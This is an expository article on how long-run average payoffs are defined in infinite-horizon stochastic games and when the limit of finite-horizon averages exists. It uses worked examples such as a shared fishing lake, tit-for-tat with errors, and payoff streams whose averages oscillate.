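# Long-run average payoffs in infinite-horizon stochastic games, and when the limit of finite-horizon averages exists

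## How a payoff is assigned to a game that never ends

A stochastic game, or Markov game, is played in stages, and at each stage the game is in some state. The players choose actions at the same time, and each receives a payoff. The current state and the actions determine the probabilities of the next state. Economists use these games to model bargaining, natural resources and climate policy, and the games also appear in computer science and evolutionary biology. Many stochastic games have no last stage, so each player faces an endless stream of payoffs. Comparing strategies then requires turning each stream into a single number.

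For a patient player, the payoff of a game that never ends is often defined as the long-run average payoff, which is the limit of the expected average over the first T stages as T grows. This limit need not exist. Whether it does depends on how the players choose their actions and on whether they keep the same strategies as T grows.

### States, strategies and plays

A finite game has finitely many players and states, and finitely many actions for each player in each state. A payoff function $r_i(s,a)$ gives player $i$'s payoff when the players take the joint action $a$ in state $s$, and a transition function $q(s'\mid s,a)$ gives the probability that the next state is $s'$. Since there are finitely many combinations of states and actions, no payoff exceeds some constant $M$ in absolute value. Every player sees the current state and all past actions, and the players choose their actions simultaneously.

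Take two boats that fish the same lake, which is either healthy or depleted. In a healthy lake a boat earns 2 if it fishes lightly and 3 if it fishes heavily. If both fish lightly, the lake stays healthy; if either fishes heavily, the next stage finds it depleted with probability 1/2. In a depleted lake each boat earns 1 whatever it does, and the lake recovers with probability 1/4 before the next stage. (If it could never recover, the depleted lake would be an absorbing state, one that play never leaves once it gets there.)

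A play is the infinite record of states and actions, and a history is the part of that record up to the current state. A strategy assigns to every history a probability distribution over the player's available actions. The simplest strategies are stationary, meaning that the choice depends only on the current state. A Markov strategy may also use the stage number. A finite-memory strategy uses the state and one of finitely many memory settings, which the player updates after each stage. For example, "fish lightly until the other boat has fished heavily, then fish heavily forever" needs two settings. Some games also include a type, a fixed characteristic that is drawn at random once before play from a distribution called the prior. A player who does not know the type, or cannot see the state, holds a belief about it, which is a probability distribution given what that player has observed.

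A starting state and a strategy profile σ, which consists of one strategy for each player, determine the probability of every finite history. This probability is the product of the choice and transition probabilities along the history. By Kolmogorov's extension theorem, exactly one probability distribution over infinite plays agrees with all these probabilities (Attia and Oliu-Barton, 2019, *A formula for the value of a stochastic game*). Renault (2019), in *A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games*, compares this with tossing a coin at every stage, which induces a distribution over infinite sequences of heads and tails.

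### The definition, part by part

Write $g_t$ for a player's payoff at stage t and $E_\sigma$ for the expectation under that distribution. The T-stage average and the long-run average payoff are

$$U_T(\sigma)=E_\sigma\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t\right],\qquad U(\sigma)=\lim_{T\to\infty}U_T(\sigma)\ \text{ where this limit exists.}$$

Adding up the payoffs usually fails because the sum diverges. Boats that fish a healthy lake lightly forever earn 2 + 2 + 2 + …, which adds up to infinity, but so does a stream of 1s, so the total cannot rank the first stream above the second. In a game with both gains and losses, the running total may oscillate without converging.

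Dividing by T keeps the utility on the scale of a single stage. A constant payoff of 2 is worth 2 at every horizon, so a ten-stage average and a million-stage average can be compared. In *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games*, Neyman (2026) requires more generally that any way of valuing a payoff stream give a constant stream of 1 the value 1.

There are finitely many histories up to stage T, each with a definite probability, and no payoff exceeds M in absolute value. So the expectation $U_T$ always exists and lies between −M and M.

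That leaves the choice of T, and in the lake it matters a good deal. Suppose the lake starts healthy and both boats always fish heavily. In the long run the lake is healthy a third of the time, so each boat's average tends to (1/3)·3 + (2/3)·1 = 5/3. But the early stages are better than that, and for this profile

$$U_T=\frac{5}{3}+\frac{16}{9}\cdot\frac{1-4^{-T}}{T}.$$

Heavy fishing by both boats gives an average payoff of 3 at T = 1, about 2.02 at T = 5, 1.96 at T = 6 and 1.68 at T = 100. Light fishing by both boats gives 2 at every horizon. Heavy fishing is therefore the better joint plan only if the game lasts at most five stages, so which plan ranks higher depends on the chosen end date.

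Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, points out that an agent's lifetime is often unknown in advance, for example because people let a system run longer when it performs well. Hutter regards letting the horizon go to infinity as the natural non-arbitrary choice. A fixed window that moves with the agent is a poor substitute. In Hutter's example, an agent receives only one reward in its life, of size (k−1)/k, where k is the cycle in which it first takes action b. An agent that looks two cycles ahead prefers to wait one cycle, since k/(k+1) is more than (k−1)/k. The same comparison favours waiting in every later cycle, so the agent never collects the reward.

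### The price, and the discounted alternative

The infinite horizon does no better on this example. An agent with a known lifespan of m cycles should wait until cycle m to take b. As m grows, so does the wait, and the limiting plan is never to take b ("immortal agents are lazy", as Hutter puts it). The long-run average does not rule out this plan, because a single reward of at most 1 adds at most 1/T to $U_T$, so every plan in the example has a long-run average of zero.

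The same goes for any finite stretch of play. Replacing the payoffs of the first million stages with any others within the bounds changes $U_T$ by at most $2M \cdot 10^6 / T$, which goes to 0 as $T$ grows. Early actions can still matter, but only through the states and later behaviour they lead to. In the lake example, even the starting state doesn't affect the long-run average if both boats always fish heavily. They average 5/3 whether the lake starts healthy or depleted.

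Losses that never stop also vanish from the long-run average if their total grows more slowly than T. For example, a player whose total loss after T stages is the square root of T has lost 100 after 10,000 stages, an average of 0.01 per stage, and this average tends to zero as T grows. *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II* (2026) applies this to a decision maker who has to learn an unknown parameter by experiment. Under the long-run average, experimentation can continue long enough to identify the parameter without lowering the limit. But a learning rule may be optimal by this standard even though every decision maker who discounts the future, however slightly, would reject it.

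The main alternative is the discounted payoff,

$$E_\sigma\left[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\lambda(1-\lambda)^{t-1}g_t\right],\qquad 0<\lambda\le 1.$$

The weights add up to 1, so the discounted payoff is also on the scale of one stage, and the sum always converges when payoffs are bounded. The discount rate λ measures impatience, so players become more patient as λ goes to 0. Attia and Oliu-Barton note that λ can also be read as the probability that the game stops after each stage. In the lake example, heavy fishing by both boats is worth about 2.43 at λ = 0.5 and 1.84 at λ = 0.1, compared with 2 for light fishing. The two plans are worth exactly the same at λ = 0.2.

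With discounting, the choice of λ still sets an effective end date. At λ = 0.05, the first 14 stages carry just over half of the total weight, and Hutter observes that an agent with this discount rate will not plan more than about 10 to 20 cycles ahead. The discounted payoff is also exactly a weighted average of the T-stage averages $U_T$, with weight $T\lambda^2(1-\lambda)^{T-1}$ on $U_T$. Neyman gives the general formula for any weights that never increase from one stage to the next, and Ziliotto (2014) uses it in *General limit value in zero-sum stochastic games*. As λ shrinks, the weight shifts to longer horizons, so if $U_T$ converges, the discounted payoff converges to the same limit.

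Discounting came before averaging. *Stochastic Games* (Shapley, 1953) introduced the model and defined the payoff as the sum of the stage payoffs. *Exact Algorithms for Solving Stochastic Games* (Hansen, Koucký and colleagues, 2012) explains that this sum could be used because play in Shapley's games has a positive chance of stopping at every stage, whatever the players do, and so ends with probability 1. Shapley also saw that play could instead go on forever with discounted payoffs. In 1957 Gillette studied games "with zero stop probabilities", as the paper's title puts it, where the sum could no longer be used. Gillette defined the payoff as the lower limit of the average over the first T stages as T grows.

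### Lower limits, upper limits and values

A bounded sequence always has a lower and an upper limit, even when it has no limit. These are the smallest and largest numbers that its terms come arbitrarily close to infinitely often. For example, if a payoff stream alternates between runs of 0s and 1s, each twice as long as the last, its average swings forever between about 1/3 and about 2/3, so its lower and upper limits are 1/3 and 2/3. The limit exists exactly when the lower and upper limits are equal. Using the lower limit in place of the limit gives every strategy profile a payoff, but it is a pessimistic convention. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Stochastic game* uses the opposite convention, the upper limit.

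The long-run average payoff takes the expectation first, in $U_T$, and then the limit. One can also take the limit of the average along each play and then the expectation; Solan (2016), in *Acceptable Strategy Profiles in Stochastic Games*, writes out both versions. With bounded payoffs, the two agree whenever the average converges on almost every play. Otherwise they can differ. For example, suppose a fair coin toss at the start decides between the stream of doubling runs and the same stream with every 0 and 1 exchanged. Then $U_T$ is 1/2 for every T, so the long-run average payoff exists, although on each of the two possible plays the average oscillates forever and has lower limit 1/3.

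So far the strategies have been given. When players choose them, the simplest case is the two-player zero-sum game, where one player gains what the other loses. The value $v_T$ of the T-stage game is the largest expected average the maximising player can guarantee against every opposing strategy, and also the smallest upper bound the minimising player can guarantee on that average. It exists because only finitely many stages count, so the T-stage game is in effect a finite game. The discounted game has a value $v_\lambda$ in the same sense. If $v_T$ as T grows and $v_\lambda$ as λ goes to 0 converge to the same number, that number is the limit value.

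A uniform value is a stronger concept, a number that each player can secure, to within any small error, with one strategy that works at every sufficiently long horizon. The lake example shows why the error is needed, even with a single boat (a game against an opponent who has no choices). Starting from a healthy lake, the best plan for T stages is to fish lightly until the last stage and heavily in that one, for an average of 2 + 1/T. No single strategy can do this for every T, since any stage might be the last. Always fishing lightly averages 2, only 1/T below the best, so 2 is the uniform value.

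### Three questions about convergence

The definition of the long-run average payoff requires only that $U_T$ converge when every player's strategy is fixed. This convergence concerns a single probability distribution over plays and involves no optimisation.

Even if the average payoff converges under every fixed strategy profile, the values $v_T$ of the T-stage games may not converge. The optimal strategies may differ for each T, so there may be no single profile whose T-stage average equals $v_T$ for every T. Conversely, the values can converge while the averages under some profiles do not, because players may use strategies that are far from optimal.

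Even when the values $v_T$ converge, there may be no single strategy that does well at every long horizon, because the strategy that secures $v_T$ may rely on knowing T. Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Neyman (2025) explain in *Stochastic Games with Limited Public Memory* that with a known end date, the balance between present and future payoffs depends on the number of stages left, while with a known discount rate it is the same at every stage. A player who knows neither has no natural horizon by which to adjust. If a uniform value exists, so does the limit value, as Ziliotto notes. The converse is much harder to establish. Gillette's example, now known as the Big Match, has value 1/2 at every horizon, but no strategy that ignores past actions secures close to 1/2 at every long horizon.

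## Two players with finite memory: the limit always exists

When every player in a finite game has finite memory, the T-stage average $U_T$ converges for every strategy profile, because the game and the strategies together form a finite Markov chain. This is a random process that moves among finitely many positions, and its next position depends only on the present one. The averages along such a chain always converge, and we can find the limit by solving a few systems of linear equations.

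### From two strategies to one Markov chain

In *The Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Limit-Average Games*, Ummels and Wojtczak (2011) describe a fixed rule for updating a finite memory. The rule determines the next memory setting based on the current setting, the game's state and the actions just played.

When two players have finite memories, a position consists of the state and both memory settings. The position determines the probabilities of the actions, and the actions determine the new memory settings and the probabilities of the next state, so earlier play has no further effect. In the lake, two boats that each fish lightly until the other has fished heavily give a chain with at most 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 positions. *The Value 1 Problem Under Finite-memory Strategies for Concurrent Mean-payoff Games* (2014) uses the same construction to turn finite-memory strategies into stationary strategies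 of a larger game.

The repeated prisoner's dilemma is a Markov game with a single state, so there a position is just a pair of memory settings. At each stage both players choose to cooperate (c) or defect (d). Clifton and Riché, in *Towards cooperation in learning games*, use the following payoffs, with the row player's payoff first:

| | Column player cooperates | Column player defects |
|---|---|---|
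| Row player cooperates | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| Row player defects | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

Defecting raises a player's own payoff by 1 and lowers the other player's by 2, whatever the other player does. Below, cd means that the row player cooperates and the column player defects.

Tit-for-tat cooperates at the first stage and then copies the other player's last action. When both strategies depend only on the actions at the previous stage, the position can be that pair of actions, so the chain has four positions: cc, cd, dc and dd.

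Longer memories work the same way but can produce longer cycles. Yi, Baek and Choi (2016), in *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat*, describe such a cycle between tit-for-two-tats and win-stay-lose-shift. Tit-for-two-tats defects only after its opponent defects twice in a row. Win-stay-lose-shift repeats its last action after a good payoff (0 or −1 in the table) and switches after a bad one. The first can repeat c, c, d, d forever while the second repeats d, d, d, c. With the payoffs above, tit-for-two-tats receives −3, −3, −2, 0 in every cycle. Its stage payoff never settles, but its long-run average is −2. Win-stay-lose-shift averages −1.25.

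### Why the averages converge

Let $P$ be the transition matrix of the chain, so that $P_{xy}$ is the probability that position $y$ follows position $x$. The entries of $P^t$ are then the probabilities of moving from one position to another in $t$ stages. Let $r(x)$ be a player's expected stage payoff in position $x$. The T-stage averages for all starting positions form the vector

$$U_T=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}P^t r .$$

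The powers $P^t$ need not converge. If each of two positions always leads to the other, $P^t$ alternates forever between the identity matrix and the matrix that swaps the two. The averages of these powers do converge, to a matrix in which every entry is 1/2. Akin (2012), in *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, gives this kind of alternation as the reason for taking averages, since two tit-for-tat players who start at cd alternate between cd and dc forever.

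To see that they always converge, consider two special kinds of payoff vector. If $P\eta=\eta$, the expected payoff is the same at every stage, so the average is $\eta$ for every T. If instead the payoff vector has the form $w-Pw$, the sum telescopes:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}P^t(w-Pw)=\frac{w-P^Tw}{T}.$$

Each row of $P^T$ is a probability distribution, so the entries of $P^Tw$ are weighted averages of the entries of $w$ and stay bounded. The right-hand side therefore goes to 0.

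Every payoff vector is a sum of one vector of each kind. The only vector of both kinds is zero, because its average would have to equal the vector itself for every T and also tend to 0. The vectors of the first kind form the null space of $I-P$ and those of the second kind form its range. By the rank–nullity theorem, the dimensions of these two spaces add up to the number of positions. Since they share only the zero vector, together they fill the whole space. Hence $r=\eta+w-Pw$ for some $w$ and exactly one $\eta$ with $P\eta=\eta$, and

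$$U_T=\eta+\frac{w-P^Tw}{T}.$$

So $U_T$ converges to $\eta$. This holds for every payoff vector, so the averages of the powers of $P$ converge to a matrix $P^*$, and $\eta=P^*r$. *When Can an Infinite-Stream Evaluation Support Dynamic Programming?* (2026) derives the same split of the space from the fact that the powers of $P$ are bounded.

The formula also gives the error. The distance between $U_T$ and its limit is at most the gap between the largest and smallest entries of $w$, divided by T. One can choose $w$ so that $P^*w=0$, and this choice is known as the bias. *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives it as

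$$w=(I-P+P^*)^{-1}(r-\eta),$$

which holds for periodic chains too.

The bias measures how much a starting position is worth in total, beyond the long-run average. When both boats always fish heavily, the bias is 16/9 for a healthy lake and −8/9 for a depleted one. Starting healthy is therefore worth 8/3 more in total, however long the game lasts, so its effect on the average over T stages tends to zero as T grows.

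### How to compute the limit

In *Solving generic nonarchimedean semidefinite programs using stochastic game algorithms*, Allamigeon, Gaubert and Skomra (2016) describe the standard method for finding the limit without adding up powers of $P$.

1. Find the recurrent classes. These are sets of positions that play never leaves, and within which every position can be reached from every other. Positions outside all of these sets are transient, and play eventually leaves them for good with probability 1.
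2. For each class $C$, find the stationary distribution, the probabilities $\pi_x$ that one more stage of play leaves unchanged. They satisfy $\pi_y=\sum_x\pi_xP_{xy}$ and add up to 1, and $1/\pi_x$ is the expected number of stages between visits to $x$. The class has the average payoff $g_C=\sum_x\pi_x r(x)$.
3. For the given starting position, find the probability $\psi_C$ that play ends up in class $C$.
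4. The long-run average payoff is $\sum_C\psi_C\,g_C$.

Akin finds three recurrent classes for two tit-for-tat players who make no errors: cc alone, dd alone, and cd together with dc. With the payoffs above, the average payoffs in these classes are −1, −2 and −1.5. No position is transient, so the first pair of actions determines the class and therefore the long-run average.

A small change makes two positions transient. Suppose the column player still uses tit-for-tat, but at each stage the row player tosses a fair coin to decide whether to copy the other's last action or repeat its own. From cd, play moves to cc or dc with probability 1/2 each. From dc, it moves to cd or dd with probability 1/2 each. Only cc and dd are now recurrent. Let $h$ be the probability of ending in cc. Then

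$$h(cd)=\tfrac12+\tfrac12h(dc),\qquad h(dc)=\tfrac12h(cd),$$

which gives $h(cd)=2/3$ and $h(dc)=1/3$. The long-run average for each player is therefore (2/3)(−1) + (1/3)(−2) = −4/3 from cd and −5/3 from dc.

As this example shows, the starting position can affect the limit when there are several recurrent classes with different averages. It has no effect when there is only one recurrent class, even if the chain is periodic. In two-action repeated games where both players look back one stage, a single class is far more common than several. *Payoff landscapes and the robustness of selfish optimization in iterated games* (2021) notes that several stationary distributions arise only when certain choice probabilities are exactly 0 or 1. However, a game with two absorbing states always has at least two recurrent classes, no matter how much the players randomise.

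Learning agents raise the same issue. In *Influencing Long-Term Behavior in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Riemer and colleagues (2022) include each agent's current policy in the position because the agents keep updating their policies. The long-run behaviour may be a cycle, and the initial states and policies can affect which one. To remove this dependence, Kim and colleagues add noise to the agents' update rules and let it fade over time.

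### Tit-for-tat with errors

Now let both players use tit-for-tat, but suppose that after the first stage each intended action flips with probability ε, independently of everything else. Play starts at cc, and it is convenient to count stages from 0. With the positions in the order cc, cd, dc, dd and $a=1-\varepsilon$, the transition matrix is

$$P=\begin{pmatrix}a^2&a\varepsilon&a\varepsilon&\varepsilon^2\\ a\varepsilon&\varepsilon^2&a^2&a\varepsilon\\ a\varepsilon&a^2&\varepsilon^2&a\varepsilon\\ \varepsilon^2&a\varepsilon&a\varepsilon&a^2\end{pmatrix}.$$

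If ε is strictly between 0 and 1, every entry is positive, so the four positions form one recurrent class. Each column sums to 1, so the stationary distribution puts probability 1/4 on each position. The long-run average payoff is (−1 − 3 + 0 − 2)/4 = −1.5 for each player.

The stage payoffs show how play gets there. Let $q_t$ be the probability that a given player defects at stage t. It is the same for both players by symmetry. A player defects at stage t + 1 either by correctly copying a defection or by wrongly copying cooperation, so

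$$q_{t+1}=(1-\varepsilon)q_t+\varepsilon(1-q_t),\qquad q_0=0,$$

and the solution is

$$q_t=\frac{1-(1-2\varepsilon)^t}{2}.$$

A player's payoff is −1, plus 1 if that player defects, minus 2 if the other does. The expected payoff at stage t is therefore $-1+q_t-2q_t=-1-q_t$. Averaging over stages 0 to T − 1 gives

$$U_T=-\frac32+\frac{1-(1-2\varepsilon)^T}{4\varepsilon T}.$$

Without errors, the players cooperate forever and $U_T=-1$ for every T. With any error probability above 0, however small, the limit is −1.5.

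| T | ε = 0 | ε = 0.0001 | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −1 | −1.00 | −1.05 | −1.28 |
| 1,000 | −1 | −1.05 | −1.28 | −1.48 |
| 10,000 | −1 | −1.28 | −1.48 | −1.50 |

For small ε, the average depends almost entirely on the product εT, which is roughly the number of errors each player has made. The players cooperate until one of them makes the first error, which happens after about 500 stages on average when ε = 0.001. That error sets off an alternation between cd and dc, and later errors can lead to mutual defection or back to cooperation. Yi and colleagues describe how, for finite-memory strategies in general, rare errors let the players escape from a cycle after a time of order 1/ε, and the starting position no longer matters in the long run.

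The order of the two limits therefore matters:

$$\lim_{\varepsilon\to0}\lim_{T\to\infty}U_T=-1.5,\qquad \lim_{T\to\infty}\lim_{\varepsilon\to0}U_T=-1.$$

If T goes to infinity first, errors occur repeatedly, however rare they are. If ε goes to 0 first, with T fixed, the chance of any error before stage T goes to 0. For each fixed T, $U_T$ is a polynomial in ε, so it is continuous at ε = 0. But $P^*$ jumps there, even though $P$ changes smoothly, because the single recurrent class splits into three.

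This doesn't contradict the 1/T bound on the error, because the constant in that bound depends on the strategies. The bias of cc is 1/(4ε), which is 250 at ε = 0.001. It grows without limit as ε goes to 0, so no single T is long enough for every positive ε.

Discounting has the same problem. Starting from cc, the discounted payoff is

$$-\frac32+\frac{\lambda}{2(\lambda+2\varepsilon-2\lambda\varepsilon)},$$

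which is close to −1 when λ is much larger than ε, close to −1.5 when λ is much smaller, and about −1.33 when both are small and equal. Montúfar and Rauh (2017), in *Geometry of Policy Improvement*, state the general point for a single decision maker. If some stationary strategies produce periodic chains or chains with several recurrent classes, the discounted payoff still converges under each fixed strategy, but the convergence need not be uniform across strategies, and the long-run average can jump as the strategy varies.

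When errors are rare, the limit approximates the average payoff of a real match well only if the match lasts much longer than 1/ε stages. At ε = 0.001, −1 is a much better estimate of the average payoff over 100 stages than −1.5.

### The best reply to a finite-memory opponent

So far both strategies have been fixed. Now suppose that only the opponent's strategy is fixed and that it has finite memory. Suppose also that the player knows this strategy and can work out the opponent's current memory setting. The player then faces a one-player problem, called a Markov decision process, with finitely many states, each of which pairs a game state with a memory setting of the opponent.

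For finite problems of this kind, Blackwell (1962) proved that one pure (never randomising) stationary strategy is optimal for every discount rate λ below some positive threshold. He treats the undiscounted problem as a limit of discounted ones, according to the abstract reprinted in Celebratio Mathematica.

Renault gives a short proof. For each λ, some pure stationary strategy is optimal, and there are only finitely many of these strategies. If $P_f$ and $r_f$ are the transition matrix and payoff vector under strategy $f$, its discounted payoffs form the vector

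$$\lambda\,(I-(1-\lambda)P_f)^{-1}r_f .$$

Each entry is a ratio of two polynomials in λ. Two such ratios are either identical or equal at only finitely many values of λ. So the ranking of the strategies stays the same for all λ below some positive value, and the top-ranked strategy is optimal from every state.

This strategy, $f$, also has the best long-run average, even among strategies with unlimited memory. Since the discounted payoff has the same limit as $U_T$, a strategy with a higher long-run average would also have a higher discounted payoff than $f$ at small λ. In the original game, $f$ needs no more memory settings than the opponent has.

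Tit-for-tat with errors is a simple test. Against it, a defection earns 1 now and raises the probability that the opponent defects at the next stage by 1 − 2ε, at a cost of 2 per defection. Defecting therefore pays only if

$$1>2(1-\lambda)(1-2\varepsilon).$$

At ε = 0.001 this means λ above about 0.499. For every smaller λ, the best reply is to try to cooperate at every stage. If the player's own actions also flip with probability 0.001, always trying to cooperate earns a long-run average of about −1.003, compared with −1.5 from replying with tit-for-tat. *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* finds the same ranking in a version where the players take turns and make errors. Against tit-for-tat, always cooperating earned 176.6 in total, while tit-for-tat earned 104.5.

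Blackwell's theorem does not give a strategy that is exactly optimal at every long finite horizon. A player who knows when the game ends should defect against tit-for-tat at the last stage, which adds less than 1/T to the average. The best plan can also change earlier. In a one-player example of Renault's, the best strategy for all small λ alternates forever between two states, with payoffs 1 and 0, but the best T-stage plan leaves this cycle three or four stages before the end and earns 1 more in total.

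The theorem also requires the player to know the opponent's memory setting. If the opponent updates its memory at random and in private, the player can only form a belief about it. In *Blackwell Optimality in Markov Decision Processes with Partial Observation*, Rosenberg, Solan and Vieille prove a weaker result for finite problems with partial observation: for any positive margin, one strategy comes within that margin of the optimum at every sufficiently small λ.

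### What goes wrong with infinitely many states

The convergence proof relied on counting dimensions, which requires finitely many positions. With infinitely many, the average payoff can fail to converge even without randomness. For example, if play moves through states 1, 2, 3, … in order and the payoffs are the doubling runs of 0s and 1s described earlier, the average oscillates forever. A strategy that counts stages can have the same effect in a finite game, since keeping count requires infinitely many memory settings.

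In a finite chain, play keeps returning to some states, with a finite average wait between visits. Yamamoto (2015), in *Stochastic Games with Hidden States*, notes that an infinite chain may have no such states, so the usual arguments about long-run behaviour fail. The same difficulty arises in a finite game with a hidden state, because treating the players' shared belief about the state as the state itself gives infinitely many possible states.

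Blackwell's theorem can also fail. Suppose a player in state n can either stop and receive 1 − 1/n at this and every later stage, or receive 0 now and move to state n + 1. Stopping in state n gives a long-run average of 1 − 1/n, so stopping later is always better, but never stopping gives 0. No strategy therefore attains the upper bound of 1. The discounted problem has a best stopping point, but it depends on λ. Waiting one more stage is better as long as n is below $1/\sqrt{\lambda}$, so the player should go on to about state 10 when λ = 0.01 and to about state 100 when λ = 0.0001, and no single strategy is optimal for all small λ.

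Extra conditions can rule out such examples. *Countable state Markovian decision processes under the Doeblin conditions* notes, citing Derman, that a problem with infinitely many states need not have a strategy with the best long-run average. The paper therefore requires every stationary strategy to satisfy the Doeblin condition. This means that, for some finite set of states and some fixed number of stages, play is in that set after that many stages with at least some fixed positive probability, wherever it started. In the stopping problem, never stopping violates this condition because play eventually leaves every finite set of states for good.

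## A player whose average payoff never settles

A player with unbounded memory can keep the average payoff from converging even in a game with one state, no opponent and no randomness. Suppose the player chooses a payoff of 0 or 1 at every stage, in alternating runs that double in length: 1, 00, 1111, 00000000 and so on. The totals and averages at the end of each run are as follows.

| Stage T | 1 | 3 | 7 | 15 | 31 | 63 | 127 | 255 |
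|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total payoff | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 21 | 21 | 85 | 85 |
| Average | 1 | 0.333 | 0.714 | 0.333 | 0.677 | 0.333 | 0.669 | 0.333 |

Every run of 0s ends at a stage of the form $T=4^m-1$. By then the player has collected $1+4+\dots+4^{m-1}=(4^m-1)/3$, so the average is 1/3. The next run of 1s ends at $T=2\cdot4^m-1$, where the average is $2/3+1/(3T)$. The average rises during each run of 1s and falls during each run of 0s, so it swings between 1/3 and about 2/3 forever, and each swing takes twice as long as the one before.

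The average can converge even if the runs keep getting longer. If the lengths grow by one each time (1, 00, 111, 0000), a run near stage T lasts only about $\sqrt{2T}$ stages, too few to move the average much, and the average converges to 1/2. Hutter gives a general rule for streams of 0s and 1s. If the share of 1s in each run of 1s and the run of 0s after it tends to α, the lower limit of the average is α. If the share of 1s in each run of 1s and the run of 0s before it tends to β, the upper limit is β. Runs that grow by a factor c therefore give limits of 1/(1+c) and c/(1+c), or 0.1 and 0.9 for c = 9. In *Examples concerning Abel and Cesàro limits*, Bishop, Feinberg and Zhang (2013) let the lengths grow as factorials (1, 2, 6, 24, …), and the average then swings over the whole range from 0 to 1.

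The player with doubling runs needs to know only the stage number, and takes 1 when that number has an odd number of binary digits and 0 otherwise. This is a Markov strategy, but it needs unbounded memory. If a player who never randomises has m memory settings, some setting must occur twice in a run of more than m stages. The player then keeps repeating the actions taken between those two occurrences, so the run never ends. To return to 1s after the run of 128 zeros that ends at stage 255, the player therefore needs at least 128 settings. Randomising does not help, because finite memory still gives a finite Markov chain, whose averages converge.

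### The lower limit and the upper limit

One way to give the stream a utility is to use the lower limit of its averages, 1/3. For any small positive margin, the average is guaranteed to stay above 1/3 minus that margin at every sufficiently long horizon. The lower limit suits a player who cannot choose the end date and wants protection against a bad one.

The drawback of lower limits is that they are not additive. Exchanging the 0s and 1s gives a new stream that also has lower limit 1/3. The two streams sum to 1 at every stage, so the combined stream has utility 1, but their separate utilities add up to 2/3.

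A zero-sum game can stop being zero-sum if both players evaluate their payoffs by the lower limit of the averages. If one player pays the other according to the doubling runs, the receiver's lower limit is 1/3 and the payer's is −2/3. Switching to a constant payment of 1/2 changes these to 1/2 and −1/2, so both players gain 1/6. To keep the game zero-sum, one player's payoff has to be a lower limit and the other's an upper limit.

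The upper limit, 2/3, is natural for a player who can choose when to stop, since the average repeatedly returns close to 2/3. It is also the cautious choice when the numbers are costs. But a player who cannot choose the end date is not assured of an average near 2/3, and the peaks get further apart. For example, the next peak after stage 127 comes at stage 511.

With two kinds of payoff, the two averages can have upper limits that they never approach at the same time. *The Complexity of Multi-Mean-Payoff and Multi-Energy Games* (Velner, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2012) describes a player who moves between two places. Each stage in the first place earns 2 of one payoff and none of the other, and the second place does the reverse. The two averages therefore never add up to more than 2 at any horizon. Yet if each stay is so long that earlier play has a negligible effect on the averages, both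 have upper limit 2.

A player can use the same trick with lower limits when the numbers are costs. In an example from *Finite-Memory Strategy Synthesis for Robust Multidimensional Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2012), a player chooses at every stage between the cost pairs (9, 1) and (1, 9), and wants to minimise the larger of the two lower-limit averages. The two averages always add up to 10, so at every horizon one of them is at least 5, and no finite-memory strategy scores better than 5. But a player who alternates between the options in runs that are each seven times as long as the last brings both lower limits down to 2, because the two averages are low at different times.

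### Restricting the strategies

Another approach is to allow only strategies for which the limit exists, such as those with finite memory. This removes the need for a convention about oscillating averages.

In one-player problems, this restriction barely lowers the average payoff the player can achieve, even when the player cannot see the state. Chatterjee, Saona and Ziliotto (2019, *The Complexity of POMDPs with Long-run Average Objectives*) proved that for every finite problem of this kind and every ε > 0, some finite-memory strategy comes within ε of the best expected lower-limit average. If the player receives no signals, a sequence of actions that eventually repeats a cycle is enough.

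However, no general formula gives the amount of memory the player needs. Chatterjee and colleagues also show that no algorithm can approximate the best payoff to a given accuracy in every problem with hidden states. If there were a computable bound on the memory needed, an algorithm could do this by trying every strategy within the bound.

The restriction to finite memory can also rule out an exact optimum. In the game with two places, moving between them earns less than staying. A player who stays n stages in each place, and lets n grow, moves so rarely that both averages converge to 1. A finite-memory player who keeps visiting both places has to move at some fixed frequency, and so can bring both averages as close to 1 as desired but never reach 1.

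The restriction has to apply to every player whose actions affect the payoff. If one player counts stages and repeats actions in runs that double in length, the average can oscillate however simple the other players' strategies are.

### Extending the average to every stream

Nakamura (2025), in *The Cesàro average criterion on infinite utility streams and its extensions*, considers the same problem for streams of welfare across generations. He first restricts the streams rather than the strategies, keeping only bounded streams whose average converges. Sums and multiples of such streams also have converging averages. On this set, he derives the ranking by long-run average from axioms, including one that says reordering finitely many generations doesn't affect the ranking.

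He then extends the long-run average to all bounded streams while keeping it linear, so the utility of the sum of two streams is the sum of their utilities. The Hahn–Banach theorem guarantees that such extensions exist. They are Banach limits, which are linear functions that extend the ordinary limit to all bounded sequences.

Linearity removes the trouble with zero-sum games, since the receiver's and payer's utilities always add up to zero. But there are many extensions, and they assign different utilities to the doubling runs. Even if the utility has to lie between the lower and upper limits of the average, it can be any number from 1/3 to 2/3.

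| Definition of utility | Doubling runs | 0s and 1s exchanged | Sum of the two utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower limit | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Upper limit | 2/3 | 2/3 | 4/3 |
| Linear extension | any c from 1/3 to 2/3 | 1 − c | 1 |

An extension with c = 2/3 ranks the stream that starts with a 1 far above the one that starts with a 0, and an extension with c = 1/3 does the opposite. The definition of the long-run average provides no basis for choosing between them. The Hahn–Banach theorem also provides no formula for an extension, so a player could not use an extension to compute the utility of an arbitrary stream.

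Economists sometimes compare streams directly instead of giving each a number. Under the catching-up criterion, one stream is at least as good as another if, for any positive amount, however small, its running total eventually stays no more than that amount behind. The doubling runs are at least as good as a constant 1/3, because their total is never below T/3. But the criterion does not rank them against a constant 1/2. They are 2.5 behind after 15 stages and 5.5 ahead after 31, and they continue to alternate between behind and ahead by growing amounts. Nakamura notes that criteria of this kind give up either continuity or the ability to compare every pair of streams.

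### When lower-limit and upper-limit optima agree

The choice between the two limits matters less when a player is maximising a single payoff, because the player then has no reason to make it oscillate. In the one-state game, the best plan is to take 1 at every stage, which is worth 1 under either definition.

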